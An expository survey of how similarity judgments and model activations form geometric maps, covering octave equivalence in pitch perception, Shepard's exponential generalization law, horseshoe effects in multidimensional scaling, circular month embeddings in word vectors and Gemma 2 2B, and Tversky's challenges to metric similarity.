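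The lack of harmonics doesn't seem to explain why the mel scale differs so much from musical pitch. Jacoby, Undurraga and colleagues (2019) also used pure tones in *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing*, and got a different result. They played two tones and asked people to sing them back. Many of the tones were far outside the singers' range, so people had to shift them into it. Suppose the tones are 800 and 900 Hz, and someone sings the first at 160 Hz. They will sing the second at 180 Hz if they preserve the frequency ratio, or at 217 Hz if they preserve the difference in mels.

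The participants were 38 musicians and 41 non-musicians in the United States, and 43 Tsimane', a society of farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon who have little contact with Western music. In all three groups, the sung intervals matched the frequency ratios better than the mel scale or any of the other scales tested. People sang a two-semitone interval in much the same way whether it was the largest in its block of trials or a medium-sized one, so they were not just spreading the intervals across a comfortable range. Both experiments used pure tones, but asking people for half the height produced a different scale from asking them to copy an interval.

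A scale based on ratios is still a line. To test for octave equivalence, Jacoby and colleagues shifted each tone by whole octaves until it was as close as possible to the note the person had sung. If the remaining difference was zero, the singer had kept the pitch class. Americans kept it far more often than chance, and musicians did so more than non-musicians. The Tsimane' showed no detectable tendency to keep it.

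The researchers considered several other explanations:

- The Tsimane' sang less accurately overall. But the more accurate half, who reproduced intervals about as well as the American non-musicians, showed no tendency to match pitch class either.
- Pure tones are unfamiliar. Tones with harmonics and three-note melodies gave the same result.
- The Tsimane' may have understood the task differently. Spoken feedback that rewarded matching the pitch class made little difference in any group.

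A difference in singing rather than hearing is harder to rule out. The Tsimane' rarely reproduced the exact pitch of a tone, even within their own singing range, so they may hear octave equivalence without being able to show it by singing. Jacoby and colleagues checked the link between singing and hearing by asking people to rate the similarity of pairs of melodies. In some pairs, the end of the second melody was lower by an octave, and in others by two semitones more or less than an octave. People who rated the octave version as more similar than the others also tended to match pitch class when they sang, with a correlation of 0.59. But only Americans took this test, because the researchers doubted that they could translate the idea of similarity accurately. They accept that the Tsimane' result could still reflect difficulty in controlling the voice.

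### Where the octave might come from

If octave equivalence is partly learned, people could learn it from the sounds they hear. A note's harmonics include frequencies one, two and three octaves above the lowest, so frequencies an octave apart often occur together. In *Learning the helix topology of musical pitch*, Lostanlen, Sridhar and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly the energy in different frequency bands rose and fell together across recordings of single notes. They linked each band to the bands it correlated with most, then mapped the bands so that the distances between them approximated the shortest routes through the links. The map resembled a helix with one turn per octave, even though the analysis used no listeners' judgments. English speech produced a circle, and urban noise produced neither a helix nor a circle.

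Everyone who hears voices is exposed to the regularity, including the Tsimane', so exposure may not be enough. Jacoby and colleagues suggest that people may need experience with music that covers a wide range of pitches, or with men, women and children singing together. Tsimane' melodies have a narrow range, and the Tsimane' appear to do little group singing. The octave's importance has also varied in Western music. Some notation for ninth-century chant, which also had a narrow range, treated notes a fifth apart as equivalent.

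Other evidence suggests that some of the sensitivity does not depend on musical experience. Grasse and Tata (2026), in *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music*, review a study in which three-month-old infants responded to changes in both height and pitch class. Amazonian listeners, like Western ones, tend to hear two simultaneous notes as a single sound if the notes form an interval that Western musicians call consonant. McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, take this as a sign that people in different cultures represent such intervals similarly. These findings are compatible with the singing results if people everywhere register the relation but use it to judge or copy notes only when their music makes it useful.

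### Several representations at once

Marjieh, Griffiths and Jacoby use the title of their 2025 paper to propose a general explanation for the disagreement: *Composite Representations Lead to Multiple Geometrical Approximations to the Structure of Musical Pitch*. They first posted the work in 2023 as *Musical pitch has multiple psychological geometries*. On their account, a listener has more than one representation of pitch, and the geometry an experimenter finds approximates the combination.

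Shepard's five-dimensional formula illustrates the idea if the radii r and s and the height h can change from one situation to another. When h is much larger than the radii, the tones are close to a line, as they were for untrained listeners in the probe-tone experiment. When only r matters, they form the circle of Shepard's endless scale. Intermediate values give a helix. Changing these values can't produce the cone, which depends on the key, or the mel scale, in which octaves are unequal in size.

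Similarity ratings for ordinary tones also suggest a mixture. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) compares ratings from 55 people recruited online with ratings from language models. The tones had harmonics and covered two octaves in semitone steps. People's average similarity ratings fell as the tones moved apart, then jumped at exactly 12 semitones, or one octave. Their ratings were consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between the averages from two halves of the group.

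A line cannot produce that jump, but a simple helix can if it is wide enough. The radius must be at least 9.3 times the rise per semitone for the octave to be closer to the starting note than the major seventh is. At that width, the octave is also closer than the minor third, which is only three semitones away. *Do rats (Rattus norvegicus) perceive octave equivalence* notes that people do sometimes rate an octave as more similar than a smaller interval. But if a group's ratings show a small peak at the octave and are much higher for the minor third, no simple helix fits them, whatever curve relates similarity to distance. Such a pattern could arise if some people judged mainly by height and others gave more weight to pitch class, or if each person used both.

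Brain recordings give some independent support for separate components. Grasse and Tata describe a study of non-musicians in which researchers could first detect a tone's height in the recordings, then briefly its pitch class, then its height again.

The choice of sounds also matters. *The 1.06 frequency ratio in the cochlea* describes an experiment in which Levelt and colleagues asked people to compare intervals instead of single tones. The map arranged the intervals along a curve resembling a parabola, with no return at the octave. Some sounds don't have one agreed pitch to place on a map. In *Methods for pitch analysis in contemporary popular music* (2025), listeners reported how many pitches they heard in short acoustic and electronic samples, and there was no sample for which all of them reported just one.

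A map of pitch therefore describes how certain listeners did a certain task with certain sounds. The composite account explains why the maps differ, but it could explain almost any map if researchers could choose new weights for every experiment. Researchers can test it by using weights estimated from one task to predict what the same people do in another. Americans' similarity ratings and singing give it modest support, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. People who gave more weight to pitch class in one task also tended to do so in the other.

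## When does a curve or a circle come from the method?

A map can bend even when the items on it vary along a straight line. This depends on the fall-off function, which relates the similarity of two items to the psychological distance between them. If similarity drops quickly at first and then levels off, people judge all distant pairs to be about equally unlike. A map that treats those judgments as distances must curve to fit them.

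### Shepard's exponential law

In 1987 Shepard proposed that the fall-off function has much the same form for every kind of stimulus and every species. His subject was generalization, the tendency to treat a new thing as one has learned to treat a similar one. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a yellow light for food will also peck at an orange one, though less often. By Shepard's law, the strength of generalization between two items at a psychological distance d is approximately

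g(d) = exp(−d/k)

where k is a constant that sets the pace of the decline. Each further distance of k reduces generalization to 37 percent of its previous value.

Shepard tested the law on pigeons' responses to colored lights and on Ekman's ratings, among other data. He used MDS to find the distances, then fitted the curve by adjusting only k. Both sets of points lay close to the curve. The leveling off in Ekman's ratings may therefore be more than a limit of the rating scale, although the ratings alone aren't enough to tell.

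Shepard derived the law from a problem that any animal faces. Suppose a bird eats a berry and becomes ill. Other berries of the same natural kind are probably poisonous too. In the bird's psychological space, that kind fills what Shepard called a consequential region. The region includes this berry, but the bird doesn't know how large the region is or where its edges lie. The chance that a second berry is poisonous is then the chance that a region containing the first berry also contains the second.

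If the space is a line, the regions are intervals. An interval of length s can slide through a range of positions and still contain the first berry. A second berry at distance d falls inside it in a share 1 − d/s of those positions, if d is less than s. If every interval had the same length, generalization would fall in a straight line and reach zero at distance s. A mixture of lengths bends the line. If lengths of 2 and 10 are equally likely, generalization is 0.70 at a distance of 1, 0.40 at 2 and 0.35 at 3. It falls more slowly after 2 because the short intervals no longer contribute.

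To get an exact exponential, Shepard assumed that the animal knows only the average length of the interval, k. The least committal assumption then gives each length s a weight of exp(−s/k). Long intervals are more likely than short ones to include the first berry, which multiplies the weight by s. Multiplying by the share 1 − d/s leaves (s − d)·exp(−s/k), and adding this up over all lengths greater than d gives k²·exp(−d/k). Dividing by the total at a distance of zero, k², gives exp(−d/k).

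According to Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, any reasonable choice of weights gives a curve close to an exponential. The result does depend on the animal having no further information. They trained a small neural network to respond to one of 20 inputs arranged in a row, and its response fell off exponentially with distance from that input. When they then trained it not to respond to a nearby input, its response dropped sharply between the two. The fall-off can therefore change with learning and be steeper in some places than in others.

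The main empirical objection to Shepard's exponential law concerns the shape of the curve near zero distance. In experiments with stimuli that people easily confused, Robert Nosofsky found that a Gaussian fitted better than an exponential. A Gaussian is the bell-shaped curve exp(−d²), which is almost flat near zero. As Nosofsky (1988) recounts in *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, Shepard replied that such errors come from noise in perception and memory, whereas his law describes a decision about things people can tell apart. Daniel Ennis formalized this by representing each stimulus as a cloud of points instead of a single point. When two clouds overlap heavily, the Gaussian noise hides the exponential. Nosofsky thought the idea promising but noted that nobody had yet tested how well it fit the data. Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, suggested that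 one simple diffusion process could produce both curves.

Chater, Vitanyi and Stewart, in *Universal generalization and universal inter-item confusability*, object that Shepard's data concern how often people confuse items, while his derivation concerns what people infer from one item about another. Someone who never mistakes an apple for a pear may still expect both to be edible.

The dispute matters less for maps than for the theory of generalization, because the exponential and the Gaussian both flatten out, or saturate, at large distances.

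### What saturation does to a map

Suppose three items stand in a row, and similarity is multiplied by 0.3 with each step. Neighbors then have a similarity of 0.3, and the two ends have a similarity of 0.09. Subtracting these from 1 gives dissimilarities of 0.7 and 0.91. If we rescale them so that neighbors are 1 apart, the ends are 1.3 apart.

On a line, the two end items would have to be 2 apart. The three items form a triangle with sides of 1, 1 and 1.3, so the middle item lies √(1 − 0.65²) = 0.76 away from the line joining the other two, although nothing about the items themselves is two-dimensional. If the researcher had used the negative logarithm of each similarity, the dissimilarities would have been 1.20 for each step and 2.41 for the ends, and the map would have been straight. But the logarithm works only because we know that similarity falls off exponentially.

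Nonmetric MDS needs no such formula, but it can still return a curve. In *Representation of Structure in Similarity Data* (1974), Shepard warned that items that vary along a single dimension often form a C or a horseshoe when the program fits them in two dimensions. Straightening a C of up to half a circle would not lower the stress, because it would not change the order of the distances.

Davison and Hearn (1989), in *Two-dimensional configurations on unidimensional stimulus sets in nonmetric multidimensional scaling*, simulated such data with different functions relating dissimilarity to distance. When dissimilarity grew more and more slowly with distance, as it does under saturation, the items formed a C. When it grew faster and faster, they formed an S. Davison and Hearn suggest reading the shape as a clue to how people convert distances into responses.

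### Horseshoes and waves

Researchers in several fields have seen the same bend. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect, after Louis Guttman, and statisticians call it the horseshoe effect. The statistician David Kendall came across it in 1970 while working on seriation, the archaeologist's task of putting finds in order. Two ecologists compared ten-kilometer squares of Belgium and found a horseshoe along which the squares were roughly in order of altitude.

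Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) worked out the mathematics in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*. They started with 669 votes in the 2005 United States House of Representatives and the 401 members who had taken part in at least 90 percent of them. The distance d between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. They trusted small distances more than large ones, so they converted each distance to 1 − exp(−d), which levels off as d grows. Classical scaling then produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

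To explain a single horseshoe, they imagined politicians spaced evenly along a line from left to right, with positions x from 0 to 1. Each bill splits the line at a random point, and the politicians on either side vote against each other. Two politicians then disagree with a probability equal to the distance between them. Classical scaling would turn those distances into a straight line. Diaconis and colleagues instead double-centered the saturated values, and found that the first two eigenvectors are approximately

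sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

with eigenvalues of 0.07 and 0.02. The first wave rises almost all the way from left to right. The second is highest in the middle and lowest at the ends. Plotting one against the other puts the centrists at the top of an arch and the two extremes at its feet. The first wave turns back just before each end, so the most extreme politicians sit slightly inside the widest part of the arch, and the real members of Congress do the same.

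It is easiest to see where the waves come from on a ring. Suppose the similarity of two items depends only on the angle between them, and we multiply the table of similarities by a list of numbers that follows a sine wave around the ring. The result for the item at angle θ is a weighted sum of the whole list. Two items at an angle δ on either side of it have the same weight, and their values add up to

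sin(θ + δ) + sin(θ − δ) = 2 cos δ · sin θ

This is the original value, sin θ, times a number that is the same for every item. Since that holds for every pair, the multiplication returns the same wave at a different size, which makes the wave an eigenvector. The argument works for any fall-off function; the function determines only the eigenvalues. With an exponential, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because neighboring items have similar values that add up, while the ups and downs of a fast wave largely cancel.

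The longest wave on a ring completes one cycle, and its sine and cosine versions have equal eigenvalues, so the first two axes show a circle. On a line, items near the ends lack neighbors on one side, which changes the wavelengths. The first wave completes a little over half a cycle along the line and the second completes about one, so the first two axes show a horseshoe. Shorter waves have smaller eigenvalues and appear as ripples along the curve in plots with three or more dimensions.

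The horseshoe can also appear without the exponential. Diaconis and colleagues found similar waves when they double-centered the plain distances without squaring them. They credit de Leeuw with a more general explanation. In tables of this type, the first eigenvector can always rise steadily and the second always has a single peak or trough, so plotting one against the other must produce a horseshoe.

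### Telling a circle from a bent line

The two ends of a horseshoe can come close together on the map. In the model of the legislators, they are 97 percent as far apart horizontally as the widest pair. *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* gives a worked example in which more saturation bends the horseshoe further. If similarity falls to 37 percent within a twentieth of the line instead of over its whole length, the ends are only 28 percent as far apart as the widest pair. The ends are still the least similar items in the table, but someone who saw only the map could mistake the curve for a circle with a gap.

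The table of dissimilarities is a better guide. Here are the dissimilarities between the first of 12 items and each of the others, if similarity falls by 30 percent with each step:

| Steps from the first item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items on a line | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
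| Items on a ring | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The rows are identical for the first six steps. After that, dissimilarity rises slowly on the line but falls on the ring. For a circle, then, similarity has to rise again at the far end, whichever item we start from. On a line, the item least similar to any given item is always one of the two ends.

Ekman's colors pass this test, apart from the gap between violet and red. The pigeon experiment used a narrower range of wavelengths, and the pigeons' responses showed no sign of a return.

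Saturation makes the test harder to apply. The last five values for the line differ by only 0.06, so a little noise could look like a return. A convincing return must be larger than the differences between repeated measurements and appear from many starting points.

### The same waves in counts of words

A language model's activations already have coordinates, so if a researcher finds the months in a circle, a scaling program didn't bend them into it. But the model's training may have done something similar. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue this for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. The simple models that produce these embeddings give each word one list, whatever its context, and learn only from how often each pair of words occurs close together.

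If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of two words and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which they occur together, the relevant table has the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive, up to 2, if they do so more often. In earlier work, Karkada and other colleagues showed that the trained embeddings are approximately the leading eigenvectors of this table, each multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. Classical scaling ends with the same step, so training turns word counts into positions much as Torgerson's method does with judgments.

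The theory rests on an assumption of symmetry:

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

For the months, this means that the number of months between two names determines how much more often than chance they occur together. March and May should exceed chance by the same factor as October and December. Karkada and colleagues found in English Wikipedia that the entries for the months depend mainly on the interval and decline almost exponentially as it grows, except where a month pairs with itself. The curve has the same form as Shepard's, but its horizontal axis is calendar time and it isn't based on similarity judgments.

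With this assumption the shape of the embeddings follows from a formula. Let x be a month's position on a calendar that runs from −1 to 1 and then starts again, so that opposite months are 1 apart. Let σ be the distance over which the exponential falls to 37 percent. The coordinates of each month are then proportional to

a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), a₃ cos(3πx), …

where, for a large number of evenly spaced words,

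aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

If σ is 1, then a₁² is 2 / (1 + 9.87), or 0.184. The next two values are 0.049 and 0.022. The first two coordinates trace a circle and account for about 59 percent of the total spread of the points. The wave that repeats twice a year accounts for another 16 percent. It lifts two opposite months and lowers the two halfway between them, which turns the circle into a saddle in a three-dimensional plot.

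The size of these extra waves depends on how steeply co-occurrence falls off. If σ is 0.1, the first three squared amplitudes are 0.182, 0.143 and 0.106, so the extra waves are almost as large as the circle. The months have the same order and calendar spacing in both cases.

Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so Karkada and colleagues derived a second formula for an open line. Its waves do not complete a whole number of cycles, and the first two form an open loop. If σ is 2, the equations for their frequencies are the ones Diaconis and colleagues had solved for the legislators, so the curve of years and the political horseshoe are the same mathematical object.

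### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. The months formed a loop, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. The formulas gave the right frequencies and relative sizes for the waves but usually missed the overall scale. One reason is that the simplest form of the theory assumes a table with no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive.

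They then recorded activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, as it processed phrases such as "The month of the year is January". The activations formed a similar loop for the months and open curve for the years. The proofs don't cover models like this, which represent a word differently depending on its context, so the evidence here is the resemblance. Maps of the 48 contiguous US states also showed the slow waves that the theory predicts for items spread over two dimensions. For Gemma, however, the researchers first set aside the largest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

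Some departures from the predicted shape have clear causes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about them. In the word embeddings, "May" is off the circle because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it is on the circle when the phrase makes clear that "May" is a month. Gemma also represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as unusually similar because each digit is a separate token.

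### Removing the link between months

If the circle came only from the months appearing together, deleting those occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the table of word co-occurrences. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together only as often as chance predicts, and kept the entries that link months to other words.

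Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order, with "May" left out of the calculation of the axes. Their scalar products also came close to the original values of the entries that the researchers had deleted. Embeddings with as many dimensions as words could in theory have reproduced the zeros that replaced those entries, but 1,000 dimensions could capture only the strongest patterns in the whole table.

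One of those patterns is the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many things at once. Here it is the time of year, which changes how likely each word is. If each word has its own peak season, and words appear independently once the season is fixed, then how often two words occur together depends only on the time between their peaks. The symmetry then follows from the model and doesn't have to be assumed.

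This also explains why the circle survives. Pairs of months fill only 144 entries in the table, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing those entries hardly matters in a large enough vocabulary. The researchers also made embeddings from a table with only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again with zeros between the months, and the circle returned. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were in no clear order.

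### A by-product or a record?

These results support two readings of a curve in a model's activations. The first is that the curve is a by-product of similarity statistics. Any set of words that co-occur less often the further apart they are on a scale, as years do, will produce waves, and therefore arcs and ripples. We should expect a rippled arc of years from ordinary training on text, so it isn't evidence that history is curved or that the model has developed a special structure for time.

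On the second reading, the curve faithfully reflects a real latent variable, as the order along a horseshoe can. Diaconis and colleagues compared the order of the House members with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a group that rates politicians by how often they take the liberal side on 20 selected votes. The two mostly matched, but the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht were an exception. Each had taken the liberal side three times, though never on the same bill, so they had the same score. They were far apart on the curve, at ranks 248 and 373, because their voting records were quite different.

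An item's position can still be recovered when the representation is curved. Karkada and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of coordinates, to predict the date from each year's embedding. Waves of different frequencies can add up to an approximately straight ramp, and adding faster waves made the fit to the training years more precise. The faster waves therefore contain usable detail about position, but this result doesn't show whether a language model uses it.

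The two readings are compatible because they apply to different features of the curve. The order of the items and the closing of the circle come from the data. December and January occur together as often as other neighboring months do, and the experiment with the deleted entries traces this to seasonal words throughout the vocabulary. The amount of bending and the size of the ripples come from the fall-off function. The latent variable is also a property of the text, since the embeddings reflect how the time of year affects the words people write in Wikipedia.

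A researcher who finds a curve in a model can therefore calculate the curve expected from the word counts and examine how the two differ. In these experiments, the differences included effects of the world wars, the second meaning of "May" and the way Gemma splits numbers into digits.

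## Do similarities behave like distances?

A map of similarities makes sense only if dissimilarities, once suitably converted, behave like distances. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that they often do not. He accepted that dimensions might suit colors and tones, but he thought that people compare faces, countries and personalities by matching features. He also gave reasons to doubt each of the metric axioms.

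### An ellipse is like a circle

The first axiom implies that all items are equally similar to themselves, but Rothkopf's listeners recognized some repeated Morse signals more often than others. Tversky adds that in some experiments, people identify an item as another item more often than as itself.

Tversky mainly challenged symmetry. People say that an ellipse is like a circle and that a son resembles his father, but they rarely say the reverse. The more prominent item usually comes second, as the standard of comparison. Tversky chose 21 pairs of countries that differed in prominence and asked 69 Israeli students which order sounded better. For one pair, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. In each of the 21 pairs, most students put the less prominent country first.

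That could be a matter of style, so he also collected ratings. Two groups of 77 students rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Average similarity was higher when the less prominent country came first (p < 0.01). Two more groups rated how different the countries were, and their ratings were higher when the more prominent country came first. Tversky found the same asymmetry in similarity ratings of 16 pairs of geometric figures, where the prominent figure had a more regular or more complex shape.

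In an experiment that didn't depend on how people understand the phrase "similar to," 32 people saw two block letters flash on a screen, one after the other, and pressed a key to show whether they were the same. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. In 19 pairs, one letter contained all the lines of the other, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" in 17.1 percent of trials when the standard was the fuller letter, and in 12.4 percent when it was the simpler one.

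Tversky found a similar pattern in the Morse code data. Of 555 pairs of signals with different lengths, people answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first in 336 pairs, and more often when the longer one came first in 181. Averaging the two orders before scaling, as Groenen and Borg do, therefore removes a systematic effect along with the noise.

Asymmetry in ratings has been harder to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, asked 84 American students to rate pairs of animals and countries, including five of Tversky's pairs. When the list contained only animals and countries, the average rating was 4.88 in both orders for animals, and 5.48 and 5.39 for countries. A second experiment found asymmetries in some other measures but not in the ratings. Ratings were asymmetric only in a final experiment, in which the same people made comparisons in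 both directions. The evidence for asymmetry is therefore stronger in preferred wording and confusions than in ratings.

### Matching features

Tversky explained the asymmetries with the contrast model. It represents items a and b by their sets of features, A and B:

S(a,b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that both items have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky supposed that people judging how similar a is to b focus on a, so a's distinctive features count for more than b's and α is larger than β.

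Take the letters F and E, and treat each straight line as one feature. F has three lines, and E has the same three plus a bar at the bottom. Let every feature count as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then

S(F,E) = 3 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8

S(E,F) = 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.2

F is more similar to E than E is to F, because the extra bar counts for more when E is the letter in focus. If α and β were equal, both results would be 2.5.

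Researchers can also test the model without inventing the features themselves. Tversky had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles and another 48 rate the similarity of every pair. Counts of common and distinctive features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation rose to 0.87 when he accounted for how many people had mentioned each feature and how many vehicles shared it.

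### Can a map keep its distances?

In 1991 Nosofsky argued that many asymmetries reflect properties of the individual items rather than the relation between them. A common item may simply be an easier response to give, for example. He used a model that Eric Holman had proposed in 1979:

proximity of i to j = F( s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j) )

The similarity s is the same in both directions, r and c are biases of individual items, and F is any strictly increasing function. A researcher can therefore keep a map with symmetric distances and attach the biases to its items.

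The contrast model itself has this form if the prominence of a set is the sum of the prominence of its features. The distinctive part f(A − B) is then f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and the formula becomes

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β) f(A ∩ B) − α f(A) − β f(B)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the other terms depends on only one item. For E and F, the first term is 6 in either order. Subtracting 0.8 × 3 and 0.2 × 4 gives 2.8 for F compared with E, and swapping the letters gives 2.2. So we cannot tell from these asymmetries alone whether people match features or measure distances and add a bias.

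But a bias for each item can't produce every pattern of asymmetry. Once the researcher has undone F, the asymmetry of a pair is the difference between two numbers, one for each item. If a is 2 units more similar to b than b is to a, and b is 3 units more similar to c than c is to b, then a must be 5 units more similar to c than c is to a. A reliable departure from this rule would be evidence against both the bias model and the additive contrast model.

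Krumhansl, who had mapped tones within a key, offered a more specific explanation in 1978. She proposed that people make finer distinctions in crowded parts of a psychological space, which makes the items there seem less alike. Her distance-density model adds two terms to the distance:

d′(x,y) = d(x,y) + αD(x) + βD(y)

D measures how many other items lie near each point. If people give more weight to the item in focus, differences in crowding make similarity asymmetric. These differences also make self-similarity vary between items, since d′(x,x) is (α + β)D(x).

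Krumhansl found some support in the Morse signals. Among pairs about equally far apart on the map, listeners less often confused those in its crowded interior. But crowded items can also differ in other ways, so Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, changed the crowding directly. In one experiment, two groups rated the same nine ellipses plus three extras, which closely resembled one of the nine for the first group and a different one for the second. Crowding should have made the surrounded ellipse seem less similar to the other eight, but it had no detectable effect.

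Corter got the same result in two other rating experiments and two same–different tasks. Crowding mattered only when people had to name a single letter, and the crowding that mattered was around the letter they gave as their response. He concluded that crowding affects which response people choose but has little effect on similarity. This doesn't contradict Nosofsky's general point, because item biases can have other causes.

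### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

Tversky adapted his example against the triangle inequality from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics. But Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all, so the distance between them seems greater than the distance from Jamaica to Cuba plus the distance from Cuba to Russia.

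He presented this as a reason for doubt rather than a refutation. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 among three objects break the triangle inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it. Corter points out that a large enough constant always works, so data without a meaningful zero can't refute the axiom. Data that give only a rank order can't either. Testing the axiom requires a fall-off function to turn similarities into distances.

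Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used Shepard's exponential. If similarity is exp(−d), adding distances is the same as multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

Sim(A,C) ≥ Sim(A,B) × Sim(B,C)

Two similarities of 0.6, for example, require the third to be at least 0.36.

The researchers recruited 431 people online. Some rated triplets of countries and the others rated triplets of miscellaneous things, such as razor, knife and fork. The researchers rescaled the ratings from 1–9 to 0–1. Among all possible combinations of three ratings, 25 percent break the rule, so they took this as the chance rate. The rule was broken by 41.4 percent of people for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and by 59.4 percent for razor, knife and fork.

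Violations were significantly more common than chance for 4 of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 triplets of miscellaneous things. When Yearsley and colleagues left out responses in which a rating of 1 made a violation impossible, the count rose to 14 for miscellaneous things but fell to 3 for countries, which was no longer significantly more than chance would produce. They had chosen triplets that seemed likely to break the rule, so these counts do not show how common violations are in general.

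The result also depends on the fall-off function. With a Gaussian, two similarities of 0.6 require the third to be only 0.13 or more. The top of the scale matters too, because the test treats a rating of 9 as zero distance. If a 9 meant a similarity of 0.5, every similarity would halve. The left side of the inequality would fall to half its value and the product on the right to a quarter, so some violations would disappear. This is the additive constant again, because halving every similarity adds the same amount to every distance.

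### Similar in what respect?

If Tversky's example does break the triangle inequality, the likely reason is that people compare each pair in a different way. Give each country a 0 or 1 for location and another for politics:

| | Location | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0 | 0 |
| Cuba | 0 | 1 |
| Russia | 1 | 1 |

If both columns always count equally, Jamaica and Cuba are 1 apart, Cuba and Russia are 1 apart, and Jamaica and Russia are 1.41 apart. These distances are consistent. But if people compare Jamaica with Cuba only by location, and Cuba with Russia only by politics, both distances are zero. Jamaica and Russia differ in both columns, so their distance is above zero whichever column people use. Krumhansl suggested that people might judge some pairs within a part of the space that reflects what the items have in common. Yearsley and colleagues object that her account does not predict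 when people will do this or which part they will use.

The other items on offer can influence the choice. Tversky asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only one of the three:

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

His explanation is that people group the countries. When the list includes Poland, they group it with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden. When it includes Norway instead, they group Norway with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. The features that define the groups then count for more when people judge similarity.

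Some of the change could come from Norway taking votes from Sweden. But Tversky also found the effect when people ranked all the options, and a new option shouldn't change whether Sweden ranks above Hungary. The shift for Austria was unusually large, as the average over 20 such sets was 9 percentage points.

The wording of the question matters too. Tversky asked one group of students which of two pairs was more similar, and 67 percent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70 percent again chose the two Germanys. A single distance measure can't account for both results, because it would have to place the Germanys both closer together and farther apart than Ceylon and Nepal. Tversky's explanation was that people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference, and that the students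 knew more shared and distinctive features for the Germanys.

Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found reliable cycles in similarity judgments. People judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No fixed set of distances from the target can produce this pattern, however similarity falls off with distance.

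The philosopher Nelson Goodman concluded in 1972 that calling two things similar means almost nothing until someone specifies in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner took this criticism seriously in *Respects for Similarity* (1993). Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others, so something has to select the ones that count. They cite an experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when given the context of pets than when given no context.

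Medin and colleagues still considered similarity useful, arguing that the process of comparison helps to fix the respects in a systematic way. A five-year-old may explain that a cloud is like a sponge because both are round and fluffy, whereas an adult usually says that both hold water and release it later. They acknowledge that scaling studies produce stable maps, but a critic could attribute this stability to experimenters and their subjects tending to pick out the same natural features. When colors differ mainly in hue, subjects have few features to choose from. Countries can be compared in many more respects, so a researcher needs to report the question and the other items along with the map.

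### One neighbor for many items

A map also limits how many items can share a nearest neighbor. Suppose x and y on a flat map both have i as their nearest neighbor, with no ties. Then x and y are farther from each other than either is from i, so the side joining them is the longest in the triangle and the angle at i is more than 60°. Only five such angles fit around a point, so i can be the nearest neighbor of at most five items.

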